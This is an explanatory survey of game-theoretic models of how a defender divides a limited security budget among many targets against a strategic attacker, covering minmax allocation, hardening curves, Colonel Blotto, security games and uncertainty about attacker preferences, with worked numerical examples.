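# Game-theoretic models of defending many targets against a strategic attacker

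## What is the problem of defending many targets?

A government that wants to protect its ports, monuments, power stations and reservoirs against attack cannot make all of them safe. The attacker needs to hit only one, and can often study the defenses before choosing a target. Economists, political scientists and operations researchers model this problem as a game, meaning a situation in which the result for each side depends on the choices of both. They mainly ask how the defender should divide a limited budget when money spent on one target may send the attacker to another.

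Most of these models date from the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) opens by quoting the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into those attacks, which concluded that "the terrorists analyze defenses. They plan accordingly". This behavior distinguishes the problem from protection against natural hazards, because reinforcing one city's buildings can lead terrorists to attack another city but does not affect where an earthquake strikes.

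### The common model

A defender has N targets, numbered 1 to N, and a budget B. If an attack on target i succeeds, the defender loses vᵢ and the attacker gains wᵢ. The defender spends xᵢ on protecting target i, and total spending cannot exceed B. This spending is called hardening, and it protects only that target. It lowers the target's vulnerability, pᵢ(xᵢ), which is the probability that an attack on it succeeds. The function pᵢ is called the hardening curve.

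The attacker can strike one target. Its expected gain from target i is the target's value multiplied by its vulnerability, wᵢpᵢ(xᵢ), so it strikes whichever of the N targets has the largest product. If that is target j, the defender's expected loss is vⱼpⱼ(xⱼ).

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) describes the problem with two targets. She limits the attacker to one strike because it might use up the attacker's resources or lead to the attacker's capture, and she assumes that an attack either succeeds or fails. She models each target's vulnerability as a continuous, convex function of defensive spending, so each additional dollar reduces vulnerability by less than the one before, and no finite sum reduces it to zero.

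Convexity, or diminishing returns to defensive spending, is the assumption most open to doubt. A fence around half of a building stops nobody, so spending on it has no effect until the fence is complete. Zhuang and Bier also assume diminishing returns, but they concede that some defenses need a minimum investment before they work well. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood draw the general relation between spending and effectiveness as an S-shaped curve, with little effect at first, then steep improvement, then a levelling off.

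### A game with two targets

Suppose a defender would lose 10 if its port fell and 5 if its monument fell. The attacker gains what the defender loses. The defender has two units of money and, for now, must spend them in whole units. Any attack on an undefended target succeeds, and each unit spent on a target cuts its vulnerability to about 37 percent of what it was.

| Spending on port / monument | Attacker's expected gain at the port | Attacker's expected gain at the monument | Attacker strikes | Defender's expected loss |
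|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 | 1.35 | 5.00 | monument | 5.00 |
| 1 / 1 | 3.68 | 1.84 | port | 3.68 |
| 0 / 2 | 10.00 | 0.68 | port | 10.00 |

The fourth column lists the attacker's best response to each division of the money, meaning the choice that serves the attacker best given what the defender has done. In a sequential game the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defenses before striking. The defender can therefore work backward from the fourth column, and it picks one unit for each target, with an expected loss of 3.68. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. For sequential games, theorists also require the attacker's plan to be a best response to every division the defender might have chosen. This condition, called subgame perfection, rules out empty threats.

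In a simultaneous game the attacker chooses without seeing the defenses, so a defender who moves first but keeps its defenses secret is also playing a simultaneous game. Putting one unit on each target is no longer stable. If the defender expected an attack on the port, it would put both units there. The attacker, expecting that, would attack the monument. The defender would then want both units at the monument, and the attacker would return to the port. In the only equilibrium, both sides use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose at random with fixed probabilities. The defender puts both units on the port about a third of the time and otherwise puts one on each target. The attacker strikes the port about 58 percent of the time, and the expected loss is 2.90.

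Secrecy seems to reduce the defender's expected loss by 0.78 here, but only because the defender must allocate its money in whole units. If it can divide the money as finely as it likes, it spends about 1.35 on the port and 0.65 on the monument. The attacker then expects 2.60 from either target, so seeing the defenses doesn't help it, and the defender's loss is 2.60 in both the sequential and the simultaneous game. This division is the minmax allocation, which minimizes the attacker's highest expected payoff from any target. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, gives a general method for finding the defender's best division among many sites.

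Brown and colleagues prove a similar theorem for linear models. When one side's gain is the other's loss and both can vary their choices continuously, the order of moves does not affect the result. The theorem extends a result that John von Neumann published in 1928. They warn against relying on it when choices are discrete. For example, a defender that must commit to one vaccine before it knows which pathogen the attacker has released is much worse off than one that can wait.

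Real conflicts need not be zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Bier notes that a target's value to an attacker may also depend on its propaganda value and on the cost or difficulty of the attack, so the Statue of Liberty may attract an attacker far more than the deaths and economic damage would suggest. Suppose the attacker in the example gains 8 from the monument and only 4 from the port. Against the minmax allocation, the attacker strikes the monument and the defender loses 2.60, the loss it had prepared for. The defender cannot lose more, whatever the attacker's preferences, because the allocation holds the loss at either target to 2.60.

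A defender who knew the attacker's values could do better than this cautious division by reversing it, with slightly under 1.35 units on the monument and the rest on the port. The attacker would still prefer the monument, and the loss would drop to about 1.30. Bier's model centers on how much a defender should hedge when it does not know those values.

### Hardening curves and contests

The example used the curve p(x) = exp(−x), in which every unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining vulnerability. It suits a layered defense in which each new layer stops the same share of the attacks that got through the earlier ones. A common alternative is p(x) = 1/(1+x), which falls much more slowly at high spending. Both curves satisfy Bier's assumptions, and both start at 1 with the same slope. A small amount of spending therefore reduces vulnerability by about the same amount on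 either curve, and the difference becomes important only when the defender wants a target to be very safe. Reducing vulnerability to p costs ln(1/p) on the exponential curve and 1/p − 1 on the reciprocal one.

| Vulnerability to reach | Spending if p = exp(−x) | Spending if p = 1/(1+x) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 999 |

Each further tenfold gain in safety requires another 2.30 units of spending on the exponential curve, but multiplies total spending by about ten on the reciprocal curve. The curves are illustrations, and nobody has measured a real target that follows either one exactly. Still, many conclusions about what a defender can afford depend on which curve is closer to the truth. The unit of spending is arbitrary and might be a thousand dollars at an office and many millions at an airport.

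Both curves leave out the attacker's effort, but a lock that stops a burglar with a crowbar may not stop one with a drill. Economists model this with contest success functions, formulas that give each side's chance of winning from the efforts of both. In the simplest, an attacker who spends a against a defender who spends x succeeds with probability a/(a+x), its share of the total effort. If a is fixed, this is the reciprocal curve again, 1/(1+x/a), with the defender's spending measured in multiples of the attacker's effort. If the attacker doubles its effort, the defender must double its own to keep the attacker's chance of success the same. Other versions raise both efforts to a power. When the power is above 1, the defender's first dollars reduce the attacker's chance only slightly and later ones reduce it more, which gives the S-shaped curve again.

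Zhuang and Bier work through a variant in which the vulnerability, or probability of damage, is a/(10(a+x+c)), where a is the attacker's effort and x is the defender's spending. The constant c is the security the target had before any spending, and the 10 keeps the probability below one in ten. The attacker pays for its effort and chooses how much to make. Suppose a target is worth 90 to the attacker and c is 1. With no defensive spending, the attacker's best effort is 2. If the defender spends 1.25, the effort rises to 2.25 because the attacker tries to compensate for the added defense. If the defender spends 3, the effort is back to 2, and at 8 the attacker gives up. Vulnerability still falls at every step, from 6.7 percent to 5, then 3.3, then zero. The first 1.25 of spending reduces it by less than it would if the attacker's effort had stayed at 2.

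### Why fixed attack probabilities mislead

Conventional risk assessment leaves out the attacker's choice. Analysts estimate the probability of each harmful event, multiply it by the damage and rank the results. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors and similar systems, and it also suits storms, because building a sea wall does not change the probability of a storm.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to bioterrorism, ranking 28 biological agents by the risk they posed. A committee of outside scientists reviewed that work in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The department's analysts had built an event tree, a branching diagram with 17 stages that ran from the frequency of attempted attacks through the choice of target and agent to detection by the authorities. According to the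 review, experts had supplied the probability of every branch, including those where terrorists make decisions. As a result, the committee noted, even a discovery that completely changed the estimate of how deadly an agent was would not change the probability that terrorists would choose it. The committee concluded that the analysis should produce the probabilities of an adversary's actions, whereas the department had used them as inputs.

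Brown and colleagues, whose paper is an appendix to the report, call static attack probabilities untenable when the attacker can observe the defense and react to it. In their example, each of three possible attacks does 10 units of damage if the defender does nothing. The cheapest defense cuts the damage from two of them to 5 and 7 and leaves the other at 10. An analyst who gave each attack one chance in three would calculate that this defense lowers expected damage from 10 to 7.3. But an attacker who has seen the defense will use the attack that still does 10, so the defense does not reduce the damage.

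The same problem arises with the port and the monument. Before the defender has spent anything, experts might reasonably put the chance of an attack on the port at 90 percent, since the port is worth twice as much. A defender who treats that figure as fixed will spend both units on the port and expect an average loss of 1.72. But that spending makes the estimate wrong, because the attacker switches to the undefended monument, and the loss is 5.

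A fixed probability is more misleading when the attacker can see the defenses and switch methods or targets. Brown and colleagues argue that a government cannot hide investments on a national scale from its taxpayers, and so cannot hide them from terrorists. Switching is less certain, and a fixed probability would mislead less against a group tied to one method or place. The National Research Council proposed three other ways to model terrorists, as people who pursue goals (decision trees, optimization and game theory), but it did not want event trees abolished and allowed that none of the three might be adequate alone. It also accepted a rough zero-sum assumption, citing a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to maximize the damage that the United States wanted to minimize. This assumption gives a cautious estimate of risk, which the committee did not offer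 as a prediction of what terrorists will do.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, extend the criticism beyond bioterrorism. They argue that conventional assessment is unjustified in general for attackers who research their options before deciding. The choice of method also changes how the budget is allocated. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the budget problem for both chance and strategic risks, assuming for simplicity that protection has a linear effect. They found that a defender facing chance risks should concentrate on the priority sites where money does most, while one facing a strategic attacker should spread the money to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. They note that neither solution matches the common practice of allocating funds proportionally.

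### From Colonel Blotto to homeland security

The mathematics is older than the concern with terrorism. In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel described a game of dividing resources over several contests, later named Colonel Blotto. In the original story, as retold in *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* by Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, two army commanders allocate troops across battlefields. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) gives the standard form, in which both players distribute fixed forces simultaneously and lose any they hold back. John Tukey wrote on the problem in 1949, and Martin Shubik and Robert Weber used it in 1981 to study the defense of whole systems.

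A separate line of research came from military planning. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, among them Brown, Carlyle and Wood, had built models in which the United States was the attacker. After September 2001, a change in the law let the Department of Defense spend resources on domestic defense, and the researchers adapted the models to make the United States the defender. By 2008, the school's officer students and faculty had completed more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure, and some of that work led to software for finding weak points in electric grids.

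Economists and political scientists meanwhile adapted the Blotto game to a defender who has to commit its money first, which made the problem easier. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, Powell explains that the sequential, nonzero-sum game always has a very simple equilibrium, whereas many Blotto games have only very complicated equilibria in mixed strategies.

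## How should a budget be divided when the attacker sees the defenses?

Powell's sequential game has a simple equilibrium because the defender can find its best division with arithmetic, allocating a little money at a time. Powell first assumes that the sites are independent, so spending on one doesn't affect the safety of any other. He treats border control and intelligence separately because they protect every site at once.

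The assumption that the attacker sees the defenses suits slow, visible spending. Powell's working paper *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) separates the short-run task of disrupting operations already under way from the long-run task of hardening sites, which gives terrorists time to adjust and strike where the defense is weak. He argued that the Department of Homeland Security, which said it allocated money by risk, did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and so could misallocate a good deal of money. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (2006), Brown, Carlyle and colleagues argue that the assumption is prudent. Al-Qaeda may not have perfect models of American infrastructure, but it instructs its operatives to gather information, so they advise planners to assume that the attacker has the information it needs.

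### The procedure

A target's attractiveness is the attacker's expected gain from striking it, wᵢpᵢ(xᵢ). The defender first spends on the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the second. The defender then spends on both, keeping them equally attractive, until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on until the money runs out.

The procedure ends with every funded target at the same level of attractiveness, θ, and every unfunded target at θ or below. With the exponential curve, a target worth wᵢ > θ to the attacker gets ln(wᵢ/θ), and the defender chooses θ so that these amounts add up to the budget.

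The defended targets end up equally attractive to the attacker because any other allocation wastes money. If one target were more attractive than all the others, the attacker would strike it, and the defender could lower the attacker's gain by moving a little money there from a target that was safer than it needed to be. The defender has reached the minmax allocation only when no such move remains.

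Some targets get no defense because the attacker would not strike them anyway. An attacker who can gain θ elsewhere has no reason to strike a target worth less than θ, even if it is undefended. Defending it would not change the attacker's choice and would leave less of the budget for the targets the attacker wants to strike.

### Three targets and two units of money

Suppose three targets are worth 100, 60 and 20 to both sides, the defender's budget is 2, and spending x on a target multiplies the attacker's expected gain there by exp(−x). The first 0.51 units go to the most valuable target, which lowers the attacker's expected gain there from 100 to 60. The defender then splits the remaining 1.49 equally between the top two targets, because equal spending reduces both gains by the same proportion. These targets receive about 1.26 and 0.74 in total, and the attacker expects to gain 28.5 from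 attacking either. The third target gets nothing because attacking it would yield only 20.

| Total budget | Spent on the target worth 100 | Spent on the target worth 60 | Spent on the target worth 20 | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0 | 28.5 |
| 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 2.71 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 6.7 |

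The defender should start protecting the least valuable target only when its budget passes 2.71. The first unit of money cuts its expected loss by 53, the second by about 18 and the third by about 10. Each unit helps less than the one before, partly because of the hardening curve and partly because the defender has to spread it over more targets to keep them equally attractive to the attacker.

Other ways of dividing the same two units do worse:

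| Rule | Spending on the three targets | Attacker's expected gain at each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the most valuable | 2 / 0 / 0 | 13.5 / 60 / 20 | 60 |
| Equal split | 0.67 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 51.3 / 30.8 / 10.3 | 51.3 |
| In proportion to value | 1.11 / 0.67 / 0.22 | 32.9 / 30.8 / 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Minmax allocation | 1.26 / 0.74 / 0 | 28.5 / 28.5 / 20 | 28.5 |

The equal split nearly doubles the loss, because a third of the budget goes to a target that the attacker would have ignored. With proportional funding, the loss here is only about 15 percent above the minimum. This is partly luck, because proportional funding doesn't account for how much protection the money buys at each place, and the minmax allocation depends heavily on that.

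Suppose the most valuable target is twice as expensive to protect, so that its curve is exp(−x/2). The minmax allocation then gives it more, about 1.67 of the 2 units, and the attacker's gain rises to 43.3. A defender preparing for storms would tend to give it less, leaving it exposed to an attacker.

The best division also depends on how quickly spending reduces vulnerability. If vulnerability is 1/(1+x), where x is the amount spent on a target, the two most valuable targets get 1.5 and 0.5, and the expected loss is 40. The least valuable target gets nothing until the budget reaches 6.

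Powell also considers threats that are partly strategic and partly not, such as a disease that terrorists might release and that might also break out naturally. Suppose the target worth 20 is also on a flood plain, a flood would destroy it, and the same spending protects it against both dangers. At a budget of 2, additional spending on the top two targets lowers the expected loss from attack by about 14 per unit. Each unit spent on the flood-prone target saves 20 times the probability of a flood, so the target gets money only if that probability exceeds about 71 percent.

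### When the two sides value targets differently

In the example, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Powell dropped that condition in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) and showed that the game still always has an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. He also showed that the defender divides the budget the same way in every equilibrium, using the minmax allocation by the attacker's own valuation, even though the defender cares only about its own losses.

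A defender who leaves the attacker with more than the minmax level can always do better, so it should not necessarily spend most on the targets it values most. Take the three targets again, but let 100, 60 and 20 be the attacker's gains only. Suppose the defender divides its budget so that the attacker's best strike is worth 35. The budget is large enough to hold every target to 28.5, so the defender can hold them all to 34 and use the remaining money to push every target except the one the attacker was going to strike slightly below 34. The attacker still strikes the same target, but that target is now less vulnerable, so the defender loses less. The argument works for any level above 28.5 and for any losses the defender might suffer.

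The resulting division can look negligent. If the defender's losses from the same three targets are 40, 90 and 200, the defender still spends 1.26, 0.74 and nothing on them. It leaves its most valuable target undefended because the attacker would gain only 20 there and can get 28.5 elsewhere.

The attacker is then indifferent between the first two targets. The defender loses 11.4 if the attacker strikes the target it values at 100, and 42.7 if it strikes the one it values at 60. In Powell's equilibrium, the attacker picks whichever of its equally good options hurts the defender least, which here is the target it values at 100. If it planned to strike the other one, the defender could move a tiny sum away from the first target and make that target strictly better for the attacker, so the plan cannot be part of an equilibrium.

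All of this requires the defender to know how much the attacker values each target. If the attacker valued the undefended target at 30 instead of 20, it would strike there, and the defender would lose 200.

### When the defender has to randomize

A defender who can divide its money finely gains nothing by randomizing in this game. If the attacker sees the actual division before striking, the defender's expected loss from randomizing is the average of the losses from the possible divisions, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. If the attacker sees only the probabilities, randomizing still doesn't help, because spending has diminishing returns and a fixed amount therefore protects a target at least as well as a random amount with the same average. On the exponential curve, for example, spending 1 on a target for certain leaves its vulnerability at 37 percent, while spending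 either nothing or 2 with equal chances leaves it at 57 percent on average.

Guards, patrols and air marshals need different models because each can be in only one place at a time. Computer scientists call these models security games. The defender commits to a randomized schedule, and the attacker watches long enough to learn how often each target is guarded but does not know the schedule for any given day. Economists call the player who commits first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) sets out this model with payoffs that need not be zero-sum.

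Suppose one guard protects the three targets worth 100, 60 and 20 and stops any attack wherever she stands. If she always stands at the most valuable target, the attacker takes 60. If she stands there on 62.5 percent of days and at the middle target on the rest, the attacker expects 37.5 from either, and the least valuable target is again left unguarded. The leveling procedure is the same as before, with probabilities in place of money. Kiekintveld and colleagues built it into an algorithm called ORIGAMI in 2009. Security agencies have used games of this family to plan airport patrols, air marshal assignments and port security (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025, *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*).

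A defender may not know whether the attacker has observed the defenses, but this often makes little difference if the attacker can strike only once. According to *Additive Security Games* (2022), the defender's best committed schedule is then also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. The result can fail when the attacker has more than one strike.

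### The Colonel Blotto game

In the Colonel Blotto game, the attacker also has an army to divide among the battlefields. Whichever side sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it, and in the standard version a player's payoff is the share of battlefields it wins.

No fixed division is safe in this game. Suppose each side has six soldiers and there are three battlefields. An even division of 2/2/2 loses two battlefields to 3/3/0, which loses two to 4/0/2, which loses two to 0/3/3, and so on without end. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025) describe each side as wanting to win a battlefield by the smallest possible margin or lose it badly, so that it wastes no soldiers.

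In equilibrium, both sides therefore divide their forces at random, and finding the right probabilities took decades. According to Roberson and Kvasov, Roberson worked out the payoffs in 2006 for every ratio of forces when there are three or more battlefields. If the two armies are equal, each side's force on a given battlefield is equally likely to be any amount from zero to twice the average. The amounts must also add up to the whole army every time, and most of the mathematical difficulty is in showing that this is possible.

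A weaker side gives up some battlefields at random so that it can compete on the others. With ten battlefields and half the enemy's forces, it leaves each battlefield empty half the time and otherwise sends a force that varies over the same range as the enemy's. It wins a quarter of the battlefields on average. With a tenth of the enemy's forces or less, it wins nothing, because the enemy can match the weaker side's entire army on every battlefield at once.

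Powell's game avoids these complications for two reasons. His attacker strikes one place and has no forces to divide, and under a hardening curve partial spending gives partial protection, whereas in Blotto one extra soldier can decide a whole battlefield. A Blotto player who had to reveal its division to an equally strong opponent would lose nine battlefields out of ten, since the opponent could ignore the best-defended one and narrowly outnumber the player on the others. In the zero-sum version of Powell's game, the defender loses 28.5 whether or not the attacker can see the defenses. Only the attacker has to randomize if it cannot see them. In the three-target example, it strikes each of the top two targets half the time, because if it struck one more often, the defender would have a reason to move money there.

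Afiouni and colleagues find a similar divide in a more general Blotto model, where the two sides also play a smaller game on each battlefield. When only the defender allocates soldiers and its payoff is the result on its worst battlefield, an equilibrium with a fixed allocation exists as long as payoffs vary continuously with the number of soldiers. There may be no equilibrium at all when both sides allocate soldiers and the worst battlefield still decides the payoff.

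### Several kinds of defensive resource

Real defenders have several kinds of resources, such as guards, cameras, barriers and vaccines, and one kind may work well at a site where another does little. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give each resource a fixed supply and assume that each unit reduces the damage at a given site by a fixed amount, until the damage reaches zero. The two sides move simultaneously, but the defender still has a best fixed division, which it can find with a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints.

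The leveling pattern still holds with several kinds of resource if each kind has some effect at every site. All the sites that receive anything end at the same expected damage, and sites that would suffer less than that undefended receive nothing. The defender also rarely needs to mix resources at a site. With two kinds, there is always an equilibrium in which at most one site gets both.

With a single resource, a larger budget never requires the defender to take any away from a site, as the rows of the first table above illustrate. A government can therefore build its defenses in stages without having to undo the early ones. Golany and colleagues show, with an example small enough to follow by hand, that with two resources a larger budget can require taking some away from a site.

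Suppose an attack would do damage of 2 at site A and 1 at site B. A guard cuts the damage by 1 at A and by 0.6 at B. A camera cuts it by 0.8 at A and by 0.2 at B. A defender with one guard and no cameras posts the guard at A, which leaves damage of 1 at both sites. The defender then gets two cameras. If the guard stays at A, the best option is to divide the cameras' time between the sites, which leaves damage of 0.68 at each. If the guard moves to B and both cameras go to A, the damage at each site falls to 0.4. The guard is better than a camera at both sites, but its advantage is 0.4 at B and only 0.2 at A.

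A weaker guarantee also holds for any number of resources. When the supply of one resource grows and the others stay the same, the defender can always find a best division that takes none of that resource away from any site. The other resources may have to move. Moving guards is cheap but moving concrete is expensive, so a planner who expects new technology has some reason to put concrete where it will still be useful later.

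### More than one strike

In Powell's model, the attacker strikes once. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* compares defenders who plan for one strike with defenders who allow for several, and reports higher expected losses for those who wrongly plan for only one. It also recommends giving the most valuable target a larger share when the budget is small. The same pattern appears in the three-target example, where the most valuable target gets all of a budget of 0.5, 63 percent of a budget of 2 and 45 percent of a budget of 6.

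The extra damage from planning for the wrong number of strikes depends on the hardening curves. Suppose the attacker can hit two of the three targets at once and the damage adds up. On the exponential curve, the defender loses 57 with the minmax allocation, and no other division does better. On the curve 1/(1+x), the defender loses 80 with the minmax allocation and 78.7 with the best division. If the most valuable target is twice as expensive to protect, the gap widens to 86.6 against 81.8, because the best division moves money from the expensive target to the cheaper one.

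An attacker who will hit both targets cannot switch between them, so the defender no longer needs to make them equally attractive to attack. It should spend where each unit prevents the most damage, as it would against a storm. As the attacker becomes able to strike more targets at once, its choice among them matters less, and the defender's problem becomes more like protecting against random events.

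### Repeated rounds

If the defender repairs everything between attacks, gets the same budget each time, and faces an attacker who wants the same things, each round is the same game, so the same division is best every time. The problem changes when something carries over from one round to the next.

A budget may carry over from one battle to the next. Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, study two sides with fixed total forces that fight a series of battles, where whoever wins most of the battles wins the war. For a large class of contest success functions, each side spends the same amount on every battle until one of them has a majority. Even a side that has lost the first two battles spends the same amount on the next one and has the same chance of winning it as before. Klumpp and Konrad note that this differs sharply from sequential contests without a fixed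 budget or without the majority rule, so the even split shouldn't be taken as general advice for long conflicts.

Damage may also carry over from one attack to the next. Security games normally assume that guarding a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but Iqbal and colleagues show that this can fail when a successful attack removes the target for good. Suppose a thief can take 10 from an unguarded shop, which then goes bankrupt, or 8 from a guarded one, which stays open. In a single month, the guard reduces the thief's takings. Over two months, if no other shop is worth robbing, the thief takes 10 from the unguarded shop but 16 from the guarded one, because the guarded shop can be robbed again.

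In their model, the defender chooses its protection in each round, and the attacker sees the choice and weighs the immediate gain against what it could still take from the surviving assets later. They solve an example with three assets and two rounds exactly, for every weight the players might place on the second round. At one weight, the defender's best policy changes abruptly. The defender stops protecting the asset it would protect most if it considered only the current round, and it leaves part of its budget unspent even though no asset is fully protected. Both sides' payoffs change smoothly through this point, so a defender that slightly misestimated the weight would choose a very different policy but lose little. The effect depends on destroyed assets staying destroyed. If the defender rebuilt each one before the next round, the attacker would give up no future gains by destroying it,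 and guarding it would deter attacks again.

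## What if the defender does not know what the attacker wants?

Powell's defender can use the minmax allocation only if it knows what each target is worth to the attacker, and governments rarely know this. Bier objects that earlier models recommend concentrating on a few targets, which nobody would do. For example, nobody would want the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, because terrorists may have no access to the virus or may fear starting an epidemic in their own communities.

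Bier and the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson published a model of this uncertainty in 2007. One defender protects two targets, and the attacker strikes one of them. The attacker knows its own gains, w₁ and w₂, but the defender knows only a probability distribution over them. The distribution can favor values close to the defender's own, as long as every other combination remains possible. As before, the attacker strikes the target with the larger product wᵢpᵢ. The defender cannot predict this choice, but it can calculate how likely each target is to be struck and choose its spending to minimize the average loss. Because returns to spending diminish, the game has a single equilibrium, and neither side randomizes in it.

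### How uncertainty leads to hedging

Suppose the defender loses 1 if target 1 falls and 5 if target 2 falls. It knows nothing about how much the attacker values each target, so it treats the two values as independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

If target 1 is more vulnerable, the attacker strikes target 2 only when w₁ is below w₂p₂/p₁. For a given w₂, this happens with probability w₂p₂/p₁. Since w₂ averages one half, the attacker strikes target 2 with overall probability p₂/(2p₁). By the same argument, if target 1 is less vulnerable, the attacker strikes it with probability p₁/(2p₂). Only the ratio of the two vulnerabilities matters, so halving both leaves these probabilities unchanged.

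If the defender has a budget of 2 and the hardening curve is exponential, the expected loss is lowest when the less valuable target is 2.5 times as vulnerable as the more valuable one. The defender achieves this by spending 0.54 on the less valuable target and 1.46 on the more valuable one.

| Spending on cheaper / costlier target | Average loss against an attacker with unknown values | Loss if the attacker picks the target that hurts most |
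|---|---|---|
| 0 / 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 / 1.80 (minmax, if the attacker shares the defender's values) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.54 / 1.46 | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| 1 / 1 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

The hedged allocation in the third row has the lowest average loss because the defender expects many attackers to prefer the less valuable target and protects it accordingly. The loss is larger, however, if the attacker wants the more valuable one. A defender who distrusts its probabilities might reasonably stay with the minmax allocation, which limits the loss to 0.82 whatever the attacker wants.

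A defender who hedges may still leave a target undefended. In this example the defender leaves the less valuable target undefended until the budget reaches 0.92, while a defender who was sure that the attacker shared its values would wait until 1.61. Bier also concludes, more generally, that a defender with a small budget should leave a target undefended if it is worth much less than the other.

Learning more about how much the attacker values a target can lead the defender to spend either more or less on it, depending on whether the value is higher or lower than the defender thought. The defender also can't decide how to divide its spending from the average estimate of each target's value alone, because it needs to know how often the attacker will prefer one target to the other.

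### When a target is too secure

Suppose now that the defender cannot improve the target it values more, whose vulnerability stays at 0.5, but can change the vulnerability, p, of the target it values less at no cost. Making p as low as possible may not minimize the expected loss, which is the chance of a strike on each target multiplied by the loss there, summed over the two targets. Lowering p reduces the loss from a strike on the less valued target but makes a strike on the other more likely.

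When p is at most 0.5, the attacker strikes the cheaper target with probability p/(2 × 0.5) = p. The expected loss is therefore

p × p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 5 = p² − 2.5p + 2.5.

When p is above 0.5, the attacker strikes the costlier target with probability 0.5/(2p) = 0.25/p, and the expected loss is

(1 − 0.25/p) × p × 1 + (0.25/p) × 0.5 × 5 = p − 0.25 + 0.625/p.

| Vulnerability of the cheaper target | Chance that the attacker strikes it | Expected loss there | Expected loss at the costlier target | Total |
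|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.79 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.79 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.38 |

Raising the vulnerability of the target less valuable to the defender from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the total loss by a third. The total is lowest when this vulnerability, p, equals the square root of 0.625, about 0.79. Beyond that point, the added loss from successful attacks on this target exceeds the loss avoided by drawing attacks away from the more valuable one.

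Bier calls a target "too secure" when its vulnerability is below the best level, and she shows that every target has such a level, however important it is. If the less valuable target's vulnerability were instead fixed at 0.5, the best level for the more valuable target would be 0.05, and reducing it to zero would raise the expected loss from 0.49 to 0.50. The increase is tiny because the defender gains little by drawing attacks to the target it values more. Bier also suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks may be a sign that a defense is working, since a good defense steers attackers toward less important targets.

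The result matters in practice mainly when the defender cannot move money between targets. A defender who can would move it from the less valuable target to the more valuable one, and in Bier's model a defender with a fixed budget always spends all of it at the optimum. Deliberately neglecting a target makes sense only when the other target cannot be made any safer, or when a law or a budget line ties the money to one place.

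Whether weakening a target helps also depends on what the defender believes about the attacker. If the attacker were certain to value the targets at 1 and 5, as the defender does, it would strike the more valuable one at any value of p, so weakening the other would achieve nothing. If it were certain to value them equally, raising p from 0.1 to just above 0.5 would move every attack to the target the defender values less and cut the loss from 2.50 to about 0.50. A defender that weakened a target on purpose with little evidence about the attacker would be gambling on its assumed distribution of the attacker's values.

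The model also assumes that the attacker's values don't depend on the defenses, but hardening a target can attract some attackers. Bier notes that some computer hackers enjoy breaking into the most secure systems, and that terrorists may get more publicity from hitting a well-defended place such as the Pentagon.

### Attackers with several aims

Wang and Bier (2011) model where the attacker's preferences come from by building the attacker's value for each target from several attributes, such as population or expected damage, with weights that the defender does not know. They also include an attribute that matters to the attacker but that the defender has not identified. When the defender is sufficiently uncertain, this unobserved attribute gives every target some chance of attack and makes uncertainty affect the budget more than in much of the earlier work.

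*Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) estimates the weights from experts' rankings of a few of the most and least attractive targets. A statistical procedure finds the distribution of weights that best reproduces the rankings. The idea is that intelligence analysts find it easier to judge whether Chicago is a likelier target than Houston than to state how much weight a terrorist puts on population.

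They tried this on ten American cities, with two invented experts. The first expert ranked New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington at the top. With only property losses and population as attributes, the unobserved attribute received 31 percent of the weight. Adding air departures and bridge traffic reduced that to 24 percent. The second expert put Houston and Boston in the top five, a ranking that property losses and population explain poorly, and the same addition reduced the unobserved attribute's weight from 40 percent to 18 percent. A large weight on the unobserved attribute is therefore a sign that the list of attributes is missing something. Because the experts were hypothetical, the exercise tests the procedure and is not evidence of what terrorists want.

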